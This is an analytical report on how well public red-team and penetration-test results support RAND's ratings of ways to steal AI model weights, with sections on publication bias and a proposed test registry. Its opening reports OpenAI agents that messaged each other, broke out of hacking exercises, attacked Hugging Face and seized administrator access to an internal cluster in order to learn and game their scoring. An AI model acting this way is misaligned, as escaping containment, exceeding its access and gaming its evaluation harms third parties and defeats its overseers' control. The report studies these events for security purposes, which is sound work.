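OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be solving hacking exercises in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated this way and about 700 that joined the attack.

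In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access on several clusters, or groups of linked computers. Along the way, they found and exploited several zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities.

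This is the strongest reason from 2026 to think that some of RAND's scores are out of date. The experts gave a lone professional a 2 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days, and the agents found several within days without human direction. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them far more computing power than its customers can use. It has not published the cost, but METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to investigate the incident, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

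In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Attackers could run an open-source model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. They would still have to pay for computing power, which may be what separates OC2 from OC3 attackers in future.

Hugging Face's own security staff and AI agents detected the intruders, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

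OpenAI reports that the agents took credentials, code and datasets, but mentions no model weights. The agents may not have looked for any. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could trick the scoring program. The largest file OpenAI describes them copying was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte, so the attack provides little evidence about whether anyone could copy a frontier model's weights unnoticed.

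### Inside OpenAI's research computers

The same series of tests led to the closest publicly known thing to an attack on an AI developer's own systems. In late June, agents took control of an internal service that supplied their software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents had again reached the internet through the service.

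By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's timeline for that day shows how the response went:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords |
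| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests |

The secrets included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The responders took five and a half hours after the alert to start the shutdown, far longer than the water utility's defenders took. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 2.5 terabytes if nothing limited the traffic.

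OpenAI had given the agents computers to work on, so they did not have to break in from outside. Their success is therefore evidence about expanding illegitimate access, but not about initial access. It fits the score of 5 that the experts gave an OC3 attacker for expanding illegitimate access. It also suggests that a developer's own agents are possible insiders, like the disgruntled researcher whom RAND put in OC3.

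OpenAI does not say whether the agents could have reached model weights. It says the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality and availability of its products, but does not mention weights. In an earlier post on research security, OpenAI wrote that its research infrastructure holds unreleased model weights, which it called "paramount to protect". But the cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents work, and OpenAI may store weights somewhere that could not be accessed through the cluster or with the 956 secrets.

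After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the main model involved into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. It may have done this because it feared the weights had been exposed, or simply to stop anyone from running a dangerous model.

No independent party has publicly settled the matter. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. METR's investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), says the investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise.

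### What developers disclose about testing their own security

Both companies say they have tested their defences since then or had already begun testing them. OpenAI paused some of its training and used the time to "harden and red-team" its research environments. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack those environments continuously, but it reports no results from either effort.

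Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives slightly more detail. The company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Giving fewer people access could help a great deal against phishing. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual numbers, but in the earlier example of a message that fools 2 percent of staff, cutting the number of people with access from 20 to five would lower the chance of fooling at least one of them from 33 to 10 percent.

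Anthropic has also used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes (isolated environments) where it trains and tests them. When it reviewed recent internal tests, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandboxing tools to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised. Most of those models were presumably not trying to escape, so the review is weaker evidence than the same number of deliberate attempts. The review also concerns containing a model, which is a different problem from keeping out a thief.

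In these accounts, neither company describes a test in which a team tried to copy model weights, or reports how many people attacked, for how long, where they started, whether anyone noticed them or how far they got. Nevo and colleagues would require an elite external red team at SL3 and above. Either company may have hired such a team and kept the results private.

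## Which test results become public

As is common, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the results of their security tests private. A commercial penetration test normally ends with a confidential report to the client, and outsiders may never learn that it took place. At several stages, someone decides whether to share a result further, and that decision can depend on whether the attackers succeeded. The missing results can therefore bias estimates as well as make them less precise.

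### From the test to the public record

Tests are a selected sample even before anyone decides which results to publish, because most organisations choose whether to be tested and what kind of attack to pay for. Red-team operations, the kind of test that most resembles a theft, are rare. In one edition of its report on its own tests, the security company Rapid7 classed 51.94 percent of them as external network tests, 9.71 percent as social engineering and 2.91 percent as red-team operations. These percentages are consistent with six red-team operations out of 206 tests.

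Some tests never produce a usable result. Leaving them out biases the breach rate only if the reason they failed to produce one is related to the outcome. Bad weather, which stopped some of the NRC's mock attacks in 2025, probably isn't. But a client might stop a test because the testers are getting too close to something sensitive, which removes a likely success from the count, or because defenders have caught them, which removes a failure.

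The tested organisation may then have a say in what is published. CISA can test a federal agency without its permission, but it drafted and released its SILENTSHIELD advisory "in coordination with the assessed organization". That doesn't prove the agency could have blocked publication, though a strong objection would probably have had some influence. CISA also left out the agency's name, which makes an embarrassing result easier to publish. It is hard to tell which results are more likely to become public under this arrangement. This agency had eight-year-old passwords and still went along with publication, but one with a worse result might not have.

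Less is made public about military tests. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E prepared a classified report on every command and service it assessed, but published only a few paragraphs about all of them together. It also withholds results for individual weapons. For example, DOT&E says in its fiscal 2025 report only that the cyber survivability assessment for upgrades to the Tomahawk missile system is in a classified report from March 2025.

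Classifying every result hides the breach rate but doesn't bias it, because successes and failures are both withheld. Bias arises when officials later choose which results to reveal. For example, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US official said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test. Such a statement confirms a success, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of systems in which the model found nothing.

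Even the public summaries have become harder to find. POGO reports that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. Two members of Congress objected in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They accept that some findings must be secret but quote the law that requires an unclassified version of the report. According to POGO, another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

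The official's concern is reasonable for technical details, because an AI model can combine facts that look harmless separately, but it is much weaker for counts. An attacker who learns that red teams got into six of nine commands still doesn't know which six or how the teams got in. Removing the links also did little to keep the old reports from anyone determined to find them, since the files were still at their old addresses on 17 August and POGO has published copies.

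Leaked test results, such as those about airport screeners in 2015, probably include a disproportionate number of successful attacks. An insider who is alarmed by a result has more reason to call a reporter than one who is satisfied with it.

Companies that sell penetration tests have a commercial reason to publish high figures, and they choose the definition of success. Rapid7 (2018) reported that its testers exploited at least one vulnerability in 84 percent of engagements, and in 96 percent of those where they had access to the internal network. Rapid7 acknowledged that testers don't always gain administrative control. Its criterion is far looser than RAND's, because exploiting a flaw on a server that gives no further access would count as success.

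Journalists then choose which parts of the published results to emphasise. In their headlines on CISA's August 2026 advisory, The Hacker News reported that the red team compromised both organisations, Starks reported that the water sector passed, and Geller (2026) emphasised the contrast, in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*. Someone tallying results from the news could record the same two tests as two breaches or as one breach and one successful defence.

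### What selection does to a breach rate

Suppose testers carry out 100 tests and succeed in 50, but only 40 of the successes and 10 of the failures become public. The published breach rate is then 80 percent, which is on the border between 4 and 5 on RAND's scale, while the true rate of 50 percent would be a 3.

The size of the error depends on how much likelier a success is to become public than a failure. Here 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures do, a ratio of four. The published odds of success, 40 to 10, are the true odds, 50 to 50, multiplied by that ratio. If p is the true rate, s the published rate and r the ratio, then

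s / (1 − s) = r × p / (1 − p)

Dividing the published odds by r gives the true odds. The total number of secret tests doesn't matter for this calculation. If the public had learned of only four successes and one failure, the published rate would still be 80 percent, though much less precise.

Secrecy can cause the opposite error. Suppose a government classifies the 30 gravest of the 50 successes, and the public learns of the other 20 and of 40 failures. Readers see a breach rate of 33 percent, or a 2 on RAND's scale. They also underestimate how bad a successful attack can be, because they see only the milder ones. The most skilled teams probably achieved many of the classified successes, so the public record would understate the abilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers in particular.

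The true rate could be far from the published one in either direction:

| Published breach rate | True rate if successes are four times as likely to appear | Twice as likely | Half as likely | A quarter as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 89% | 94% |
| 95% | 83% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A published rate of 50 percent is the least informative, since the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent if successes were up to four times as likely to be published as failures, or the reverse. Selective publication distorts very high rates less. Positive Technologies reported that its testers got into 96 percent of organisations. Even if it was four times as likely to include a success as a failure, the true rate would be 86 percent, which is still a 5. Selective publication alone is therefore unlikely to explain the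 highest commercial breach rates.

Readers who know how many tests took place can set limits on the true rate without knowing the ratio. In the first example, 50 of the 100 results are missing. The true rate would be 40 percent if all of those were failures and 90 percent if all were successes. If only ten results were missing and 72 of the 90 published tests had succeeded, the published rate would again be 80 percent, but the true rate would be between 72 and 82 percent. The gap between the limits equals the share of results that are missing, so the number of tests is worth publishing even when the results are secret.

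### How strong the selection might be

Nobody has measured the ratio for authorised attacks, because that would require a complete list of them. Medical researchers have such a list for some drugs, because a company seeking approval for a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they are later published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared FDA records with journal articles for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA considered positive but only seven of the 15 others. The remaining eight were unpublished or were reported in a way that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. For 12 older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported just 11 percent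 of the trials that were not positive.

If test results reached the public in the same proportions as those of the newer drug trials, a published breach rate of 80 percent would mean a true rate of about 65 percent. If all successes but only 11 percent of failures were published, the same published rate would mean a true rate of about 31 percent. These figures only illustrate how selective publication can distort a breach rate. Turner and colleagues studied few trials of one class of drug, and the incentives in drug trials are different. A drug company runs the trial and wants it to succeed, whereas in a penetration test the tester may want to advertise a success that the client wants to hide.

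Scargle, in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, argues that under almost any reasonable model, a small number of unpublished studies produces a significant bias. He also criticises a common method of estimating how much harm unpublished studies could do, because it treats them as an unbiased sample. In the first example above, half of all tests succeed but only ten of the 50 unpublished ones do, so it would be wrong to assume that the unpublished tests resemble either the published ones or the average.

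Statisticians can sometimes detect selective publication from published results alone. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) estimated publication bias from funnel plots, which show each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with weak effects are missing, the plot is lopsided. This method works only for studies that estimate comparable effects, so it can't be used on red-team reports, which are mostly single cases with different goals.

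Even a thorough literature search misses unpublished results. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) followed references from one publication to the next and found 16 papers on 15 AI systems for penetration testing. Such a search can't find a system that nobody wrote up because it failed badly, or one that its owner kept secret because it worked well.

Victims leave most real breaches unreported, which limits their use as an independent check on test results. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) examines police records of cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons. In an average month, 0.03 percent of companies in one canton and 0.01 percent in the other reported an incident. The paper's preliminary estimate puts the true monthly rates between 2.4 and 17.9 percent, which means that more than 99 percent of incidents never entered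 the records. The estimate depends on finding factors that affect only crime or only reporting, which is difficult. At the highest rate, about nine in ten companies would have at least one incident a year if the months were independent, so the figure presumably includes many minor incidents.

Bellert and colleagues also point out that a crime is recorded only if it is detected or reported, so a change in the number of records may reflect a change in crime or in detection and reporting. The same is true of published tests. If CISA released twice as many accounts of successful operations next year, it might have broken into more organisations or just become more willing to publish.

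### Ranking the sources by completeness

A complete source would give the number of tests, the number of successes and failures, and the reason for every missing result. The sources differ a good deal in how close they come:

| Rank | Kind of source | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled programme that reports every exercise | The NRC's mock attacks on nuclear plants | The winner of each indeterminate exercise |
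| 2 | Pooled series without failures | CISA's risk and vulnerability assessments | The number of organisations that kept the testers out |
| 3 | Case report released with the target's cooperation | SILENTSHIELD | The results of the operations that CISA did not publish |
| 4 | Leak | Airport tests in 2015 | The rounds that nobody leaked, and an official count |
| 5 | Marketing | Rapid7's 84 percent | Any outside check on which tests and successes count |

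The military assessments fall between the first two ranks. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* summary for fiscal 2021 lists all 45 assessments, and DOT&E reported 49 for the following year. But DOT&E did not publish individual results, so readers can't tell how many succeeded.

The ranking orders sources by how complete they are, not by how valuable they are. A case report gives far more detail about how an attack unfolds than a pooled series does. The leaked airport figure at least included the three failures. Marketing comes last because the seller controls the sample, the definition and the decision to publish. A vendor that opened its full records to an auditor could move to the top.

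### When one success is enough

Some questions can be answered without a representative sample. If one team of four copied a company's most sensitive files in a month, then a team of four can do that to at least one company, however many similar teams had failures that went unpublished. On this view, it matters little which results become public, and searching for unpublished failures is a distraction.

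This holds if the question is whether an attack is possible at all, the account of the attack is reliable, and the testers had no help that a real attacker would lack. It also holds for criminals who will accept any victim.

RAND's scores estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. A method that works 2 percent of the time will probably succeed at least once in 100 tests, and that success may be the only result anyone publishes. It would show that the method can work, but the correct score would still be 1. RAND's rule for placing defences depends on whether a score is above 1, so a developer deciding when to defend against an attack needs to know roughly how often it works.

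A lack of published successes is weak evidence that an attack is impossible, particularly if a government would classify that kind of attack. For the methods that experts rate 1 for every attacker less capable than a state, it could mean that teams with modest resources fail, that nobody has let them try, or that they succeeded but aren't allowed to say so.

### What a registry of tests would have to record

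To counter selective publication, medical researchers register trials before they start, so that missing results are visible. Medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made reporting results compulsory. Registration may have helped make reporting of the newer antidepressant trials more accurate, but the remaining gap shows that it isn't enough by itself.

A registry of security tests would also have to deal with biases other than publication. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) uses a framework by Christey and Martin, who maintained two collections of vulnerability data. They distinguish selection bias (what researchers study), publication bias, abstraction bias (how a database decides what gets its own entry) and measurement bias, such as overestimating a flaw's severity. An entry would need at least seven items to let readers judge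 these:

| Item | What to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems, buildings and methods that the testers could and could not attack | Whether a method failed or the testers never tried it |
| Time | Days of preparation and days of attack | Whether a defence held or the test ended too soon |
| Budget | Number of testers, total cost and spending on AI models | Which of RAND's attacker classes the team resembles |
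| Starting access | Accounts, documents and equipment at the start, and any help later | Whether the team achieved initial access itself |
| Goal | The objective, fixed before the test | Whether the testers reached it or redefined success |
| Result | Every method tried, whether it worked, and the furthest point reached | How often each method succeeds |
| Detection | When the defenders noticed, what they did and whether anyone had tipped them off | Whether a thief would have had time to copy the weights |

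For an AI developer, the most useful goal to give a red team would be to copy out a dummy file as large as the real weights. That would test the last step of the theft without exposing anything valuable.

The registry would need a way to make companies take part, as the FDA can by refusing approval. A voluntary registry would mostly collect the tests that companies were happy to share. European financial supervisors may have power like the FDA's, since they can already require tests and detailed reports on them.

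Confidentiality would be harder to protect for AI developers than for banks, because so few companies train the most capable models that readers might identify the one behind an anonymous entry. The registry could keep the full entries secret and publish totals covering several years, after the companies had fixed the flaws. A company might still hire a cheaper team or exclude its weakest systems if it expected its result to count against it. The registry would therefore have to publish the tests' budgets and scope with the totals, so that readers could judge whether good results came from strong defences or easy tests.

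## Test results set against the weight-theft ratings, vector by vector

Nobody keeps such a registry, so any comparison with RAND's ratings has to rely on the tests that are public. Those tests provide useful evidence about only a third of the 38 attack vectors.

The table follows the order of RAND's list. A result "supports" the scores if it is roughly what they predict, and "undercuts" a score if it suggests the score should be higher. A strong verdict is based on several tests of targets at least as well protected as RAND's average company. A weak one is usually based on a single case or a poor match.

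| Attack vector | Scores for OC1, OC2, OC3 | Best test evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3, 4, 4 | CISA's team entered a federal agency through an unpatched server | Supports, moderately |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2, 2, 3 | None | Silent |
| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4 | OpenAI's agents found several within days, using a great deal of computing power | Undercuts the 2, weakly |
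| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1, 1, 2 | None | Silent |
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5 | Phishing links worked at up to 60% of organisations in CISA's fiscal 2023 assessments | Supports, moderately |
| Password guessing and cracking | 2, 2, 3 | Inspectors cracked 21% of Interior Department passwords; CISA cracked none of 725 service accounts | Supports for outsiders, moderately |
| Exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4 | CISA's team found stored passwords or keys in three of three operations | Supports, strongly |
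| Expanding illegitimate access | 2, 3, 5 | CISA's team, once inside, took control of the domain in five of five operations | Supports, strongly |
| Encryption flaws; secrets that undermine a protocol | 1, 1, 2 each | None | Silent |
| Intentional backdoors in access control | 1, 1, 1 | None | Silent |
| Code flaws in access control | 1, 1, 2 | Reviewers defeated voting systems from four of four manufacturers | Undercuts, weakly |
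| Misconfiguration | 2, 2, 3 | A badly configured server gave CISA's team the domain in 2022 | Supports, moderately |
| Less secure copies of data | 2, 2, 3 | An old backup file gave CISA's team a privileged password | Supports, weakly |
| Less secure ways to log in | 1, 1, 2 | One hospital application let testers in without a second factor | Nearly silent |
| Flaws in machine-learning software; compromise of its suppliers | 1, 2, 4 each | None | Silent |
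| Prompts that make a model run code | 2, 3, 4 | None | Silent |
| Model extraction | 1, 1, 1 | Researchers extracted a component of several OpenAI models | Undercuts, weakly |
| Model distillation | 1, 1, 2 | None | Silent |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 1, 1, 2 | CISA's team failed to reach two industrial networks | Supports, weakly |
| Side-channel attacks | 1, 1, 1 | Research demonstrations only | Nearly silent |
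| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2 | A Michigan team watched a server room through open webcams | Nearly silent |
| Direct physical access | 1, 1, 3 | GAO investigators entered closed areas at eight of 16 medical facilities | Undercuts the 1s, weakly |
| Planting portable devices | 2, 2, 4 | People opened files on 45% of dropped USB drives | Supports, moderately |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 1, 1, 3 | None | Silent |
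| Evading physical access controls; defeating hardware protections | 1, 1, 1 each | None with a usable count | Silent |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1 | Mock attackers won two of 71 exercises at heavily guarded nuclear plants | Nearly silent |
| Military takeover | 1, 1, 1 | None | Silent |
| Services and equipment; outside code | 1, 2, 4 each | None | Silent |
| Vendors with access to information | 1, 1, 2 | None | Silent |
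| Bribes; extortion | 1, 1, 4 each | None | Silent |
| Placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation | 1, 1, 1 each | None | Silent |
| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | 1, 1, 2 | None | Silent |

The tests support the scores for nine vectors, cast some doubt on four, and provide little or no evidence about the other 25. Support is strongest for exposed credentials and expanding illegitimate access, because red teams kept succeeding with both on networks that were often better protected than average. Support is weaker for unpatched software and misconfiguration, because testers often mention these faults but rarely report how many organisations they tried to exploit them in.

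Whether a test supports RAND's ratings sometimes depends on how the reader classifies it. RAND gives escalating privileges (gaining more rights than an account should have) as an example of expanding illegitimate access, which scores 5 for OC3 attackers. But its appendix also lists flaws that allow privilege escalation as a major category of access-control code flaws, which score only 2. A red team's use of such a flaw on the way to domain compromise therefore confirms the 5 if it is classified as expanding access, or undercuts the 2 if it is classified as exploiting a code flaw. Similarly, RAND counts the use of default passwords as password guessing, whereas CISA's testers record it as the use of valid accounts.

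### Methods that testers can't or won't use

Authorised tests provide almost no evidence about bribery, extortion, planted staff, stockpiled zero-days or emanations (signals that leak from equipment). Testers are not allowed to bribe or threaten people. To plant an employee, they would have to get a colleague hired by the client and leave them in the job, probably for longer than most tests last. Attacks on emanations need specialised skills, and few ordinary companies have defences against them to test.

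Stockpiling zero-days is a poor investment for testers. RAND puts the market price of a single flaw between $10,000 and $2.5 million and cites a study in which the median flaw went undetected by outsiders for five years. A state can use a flaw repeatedly during that time, but a tester normally has to tell the client about it, and the flaw loses most of its value once the vendor patches it.

The lack of tests is not a reason to trust a low score. The appendix supports most of these vectors with real cases, such as two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for giving China military information in exchange for bribes. Its account of extortion is hard to reconcile with the scores. The experts gave OC1 and OC2 attackers a 1, yet RAND writes that "even fairly noncapable actors can have significant leverage", since a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. The experts may have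 thought that a lone attacker would seldom take the risk or get useful help from a frightened employee, but authorised tests can't settle whether that is true.

Testers could use a mild form of bribery, such as RAND's example of paying an employee to try out a "demo product" that the employee believes is legitimate. But such a test would be hard to distinguish from social engineering, which already scores 5 for OC3 attackers.

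### Whether undercover entries justify higher physical scores

RAND's names for the physical vectors are misleading. Its appendix defines "evasion of physical access control systems" as defeating the digital parts of physical security, such as cameras, alarms and electronic locks. Impersonation and talking one's way past a guard count as direct physical access. GAO's undercover entries are therefore mainly evidence about direct physical access, which scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 attackers and 3 for OC3. They have little to do with evasion of access control systems, which scores 1 for all three.

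The most relevant result is that GAO investigators entered closed areas at eight of 16 veterans' medical facilities. If those entries counted as successes in RAND's sense, the one-sided lower bound on the success rate would be 28 percent, high enough to rule out a rating of 1. But hospitals are unusually open buildings, and the investigators did not try to use a computer or reach a server.

But RAND's average company is also quite open. Its SL1 benchmark doesn't include office security or a rule that weights stay on servers and off local devices such as laptops. Both first appear at SL2. An intruder at an SL1 company might therefore find the weights, or a computer with access to them, in an ordinary office. RAND adds that a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs $180, which even an amateur can afford.

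That leaves the attacker's willingness to risk arrest. If half of all attempts would succeed, the score stays at 1 as long as no more than 40 percent of attackers would go ahead (0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent). Many amateurs would probably refuse to enter a building under a false name, but a professional thief who had chosen a particular company might do it. The tests therefore give some reason to raise the OC2 score from 1 to 2.

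### Where a new result would matter

Sorting the 38 vectors by the weakest attacker class that scores above 1 shows where RAND's rule places the defences:

| Weakest class that scores above 1 | Number of vectors | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | SL1 |
| OC2 | 5 | SL2 |
| OC3 | 14 | SL3 |
| OC4 | 8 | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1 | SL5 |

The defences against the first ten vectors are already at the lowest level, so further successful attacks in tests can't move them lower. Exposed credentials, for example, score 3 even for amateurs, so if more red teams found passwords on shared drives, the defences would still belong at the same level. Most of the testing has been on these ten vectors. They include eight of the nine vectors whose scores the tests support, and the ninth is access to isolated networks.

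By contrast, a small test could matter a great deal for a vector that scores 1. If results were not published selectively, two successes in two well-matched tests would rule out that score, and even one success should make a reader who was unsure about the score noticeably less confident in it.

The rule helps a developer decide where to put its defences, but a developer that also wants to estimate its overall risk will care whether a vector deserves a 4 or a 5. The experts also sometimes departed from the rule. Direct physical access scores 1 for OC2, so by the rule its defences should start at SL3, but the SL2 benchmark already includes guarded data centres, office security and a visitor log. Raising the OC2 score to 2 would therefore change little in practice. Raising the score for amateurs would matter more, because some of these measures would then belong at SL1.

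### The nine vectors that score 1 up to OC3

No published test clearly contradicts any of these nine scores. For four of the vectors, there are no published test results to compare with the scores: intentional backdoors, planted job candidates, leverage over the organisation (for instance, an investor who pushes it into a partnership that gives outsiders access) and military takeover. Testing is hardly necessary to support the low score for military takeover, since RAND says it is open only to states and exceptionally large criminal organisations.

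Two more vectors were tested only on unsuitable targets. The voting machines had little hardware protection to defeat, and the nuclear plants had far more guards than an ordinary office. For armed break-ins, RAND's only example is a real crime, in which thieves incapacitated a guard at a data facility in Chicago and took server equipment. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. This suggests that robbing a data centre doesn't require a state's resources, but a success rate can't be estimated from one facility, and the thieves may have wanted only the hardware.

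The scores for the remaining three vectors are easier to doubt, because people without a state's resources have demonstrated each of them.

- For model extraction, or inferring weights from a model's answers, RAND cites researchers who extracted the embedding matrices, one component of the weights, from several OpenAI models using ordinary customer access. Whether a component would help a thief is an open question, and the experts' opinions of the method ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.
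- In one side-channel demonstration, researchers outside a room extracted decryption keys from a computer inside it with equipment that cost $3,000. That is within an OC2 budget, and a key that unlocks encrypted weights would count as a success for RAND. But a demonstration doesn't show how often the method would work in a company's server room.
- For evading physical access controls, RAND's examples include security researchers who copied hotel master keys and activists who got into hundreds of thousands of security cameras.

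The last of these scores looks the most doubtful. RAND's examples show that small groups can defeat some commercial locks and cameras, the kind of products an average company buys. The examples don't contradict the score of 1, which still allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. Testing the electronic locks of ten ordinary offices and publishing every result would tell us more than another hundred phishing campaigns. A higher OC3 score for this vector or for side channels would move defences from SL4 to SL3, including, for side channels, RAND's requirement for protection against the simplest attacks on emanations.

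### Copying out the weights

Even if all 38 scores were correct, they would not show how likely a thief is to get the weights out unnoticed, because bulk copying of the weights is not one of the vectors.

The tests barely cover moving the data out either. CISA's teams sent out a gigabyte of mock data in two operations, and one organisation reacted within hours. The largest volume to go unnoticed was 8 gigabytes of traffic, which a faulty program produced in one afternoon at a federal agency. At that rate, a thief would have to avoid detection for 125 afternoons, or about six months of working days, to copy one terabyte, and a frontier model's weights take up more than that.

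However, the 8 gigabytes were an accident, not a test of how much the agency would overlook. Over five hours, they averaged less than four megabits per second, slower than many home connections. Links inside data centres are far faster. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours, and at 100 gigabits per second it takes 80 seconds. A defender who reacts within hours, as in CISA's test, could be too late to stop the transfer.

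A fast internal link only moves the weights from one machine to another, so the thief still needs a way to get them out, such as the data centre's internet connection, a portable drive or a cloud account. Cloud storage may be the easiest of these, since the data need not pass through the company's office network. RAND describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 because an access token gave wider permissions than intended.

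A developer can slow the theft of weights by limiting how fast data can leave its machines. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware-enforced output limits. At 32 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte would take a year, but a model with millions of users has to send out data much faster than that. The limit has to apply to the machines that hold the weights and allow little more than the model's answers require. No published test has measured how well such a limit works.

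### From agencies to AI developers

Most of the counted results come from government bodies, hospitals and infrastructure operators. They may not apply to RAND's average technology company, which may be easier to attack than a leading AI developer.

Some of the agencies' problems, such as the eight-year-old passwords and neglected servers in SILENTSHIELD, are typical of old organisations. A young company that runs on modern cloud services should have fewer of them, but it may have other weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' openness may make them more likely to answer a request that looks like professional interest, and that functionality and collaboration often take priority over installing updates promptly in research environments. RAND also considers machine-learning software less secure than the software most engineers are used to.

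The results on credentials and movement inside networks probably apply best to AI developers, who depend on employees, passwords and central account systems just as agencies do. CISA's failures to reach industrial networks apply least. A utility can disconnect its control equipment from the internet, but RAND assumes that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights.

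More than one organisation may also hold the weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it did not distribute its unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft. A test of one company's offices and networks would miss weaknesses at the other.

Real breaches of technology companies offer a rough check on the ratings and test results. Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group of hackers, some of them teenagers. According to RAND, the group gained access to sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, the login provider Okta and many other companies. Its methods included targeted phishing and SIM swapping, which means taking over a victim's phone number to receive any login codes sent by text message. These companies presumably had better security than RAND's average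 company, so the breaches support the high scores for social engineering and suggest that the agencies' weaknesses are not limited to government.

The Okta breach is also evidence about two vectors that authorised tests rarely cover: vendors with access to information, and the services an organisation uses. Lapsus$ reached Okta through an outside vendor, and through Okta it could access 366 other companies. The experts gave attackers below OC3 a 1 for vendors, and Lapsus$, which included teenagers, may not have had the resources of OC3. But nobody knows how many companies Lapsus$ tried and failed to enter, so we can't calculate a success rate. The 366 companies also count as roughly one success, because the group had to defeat only one login provider to reach them all.
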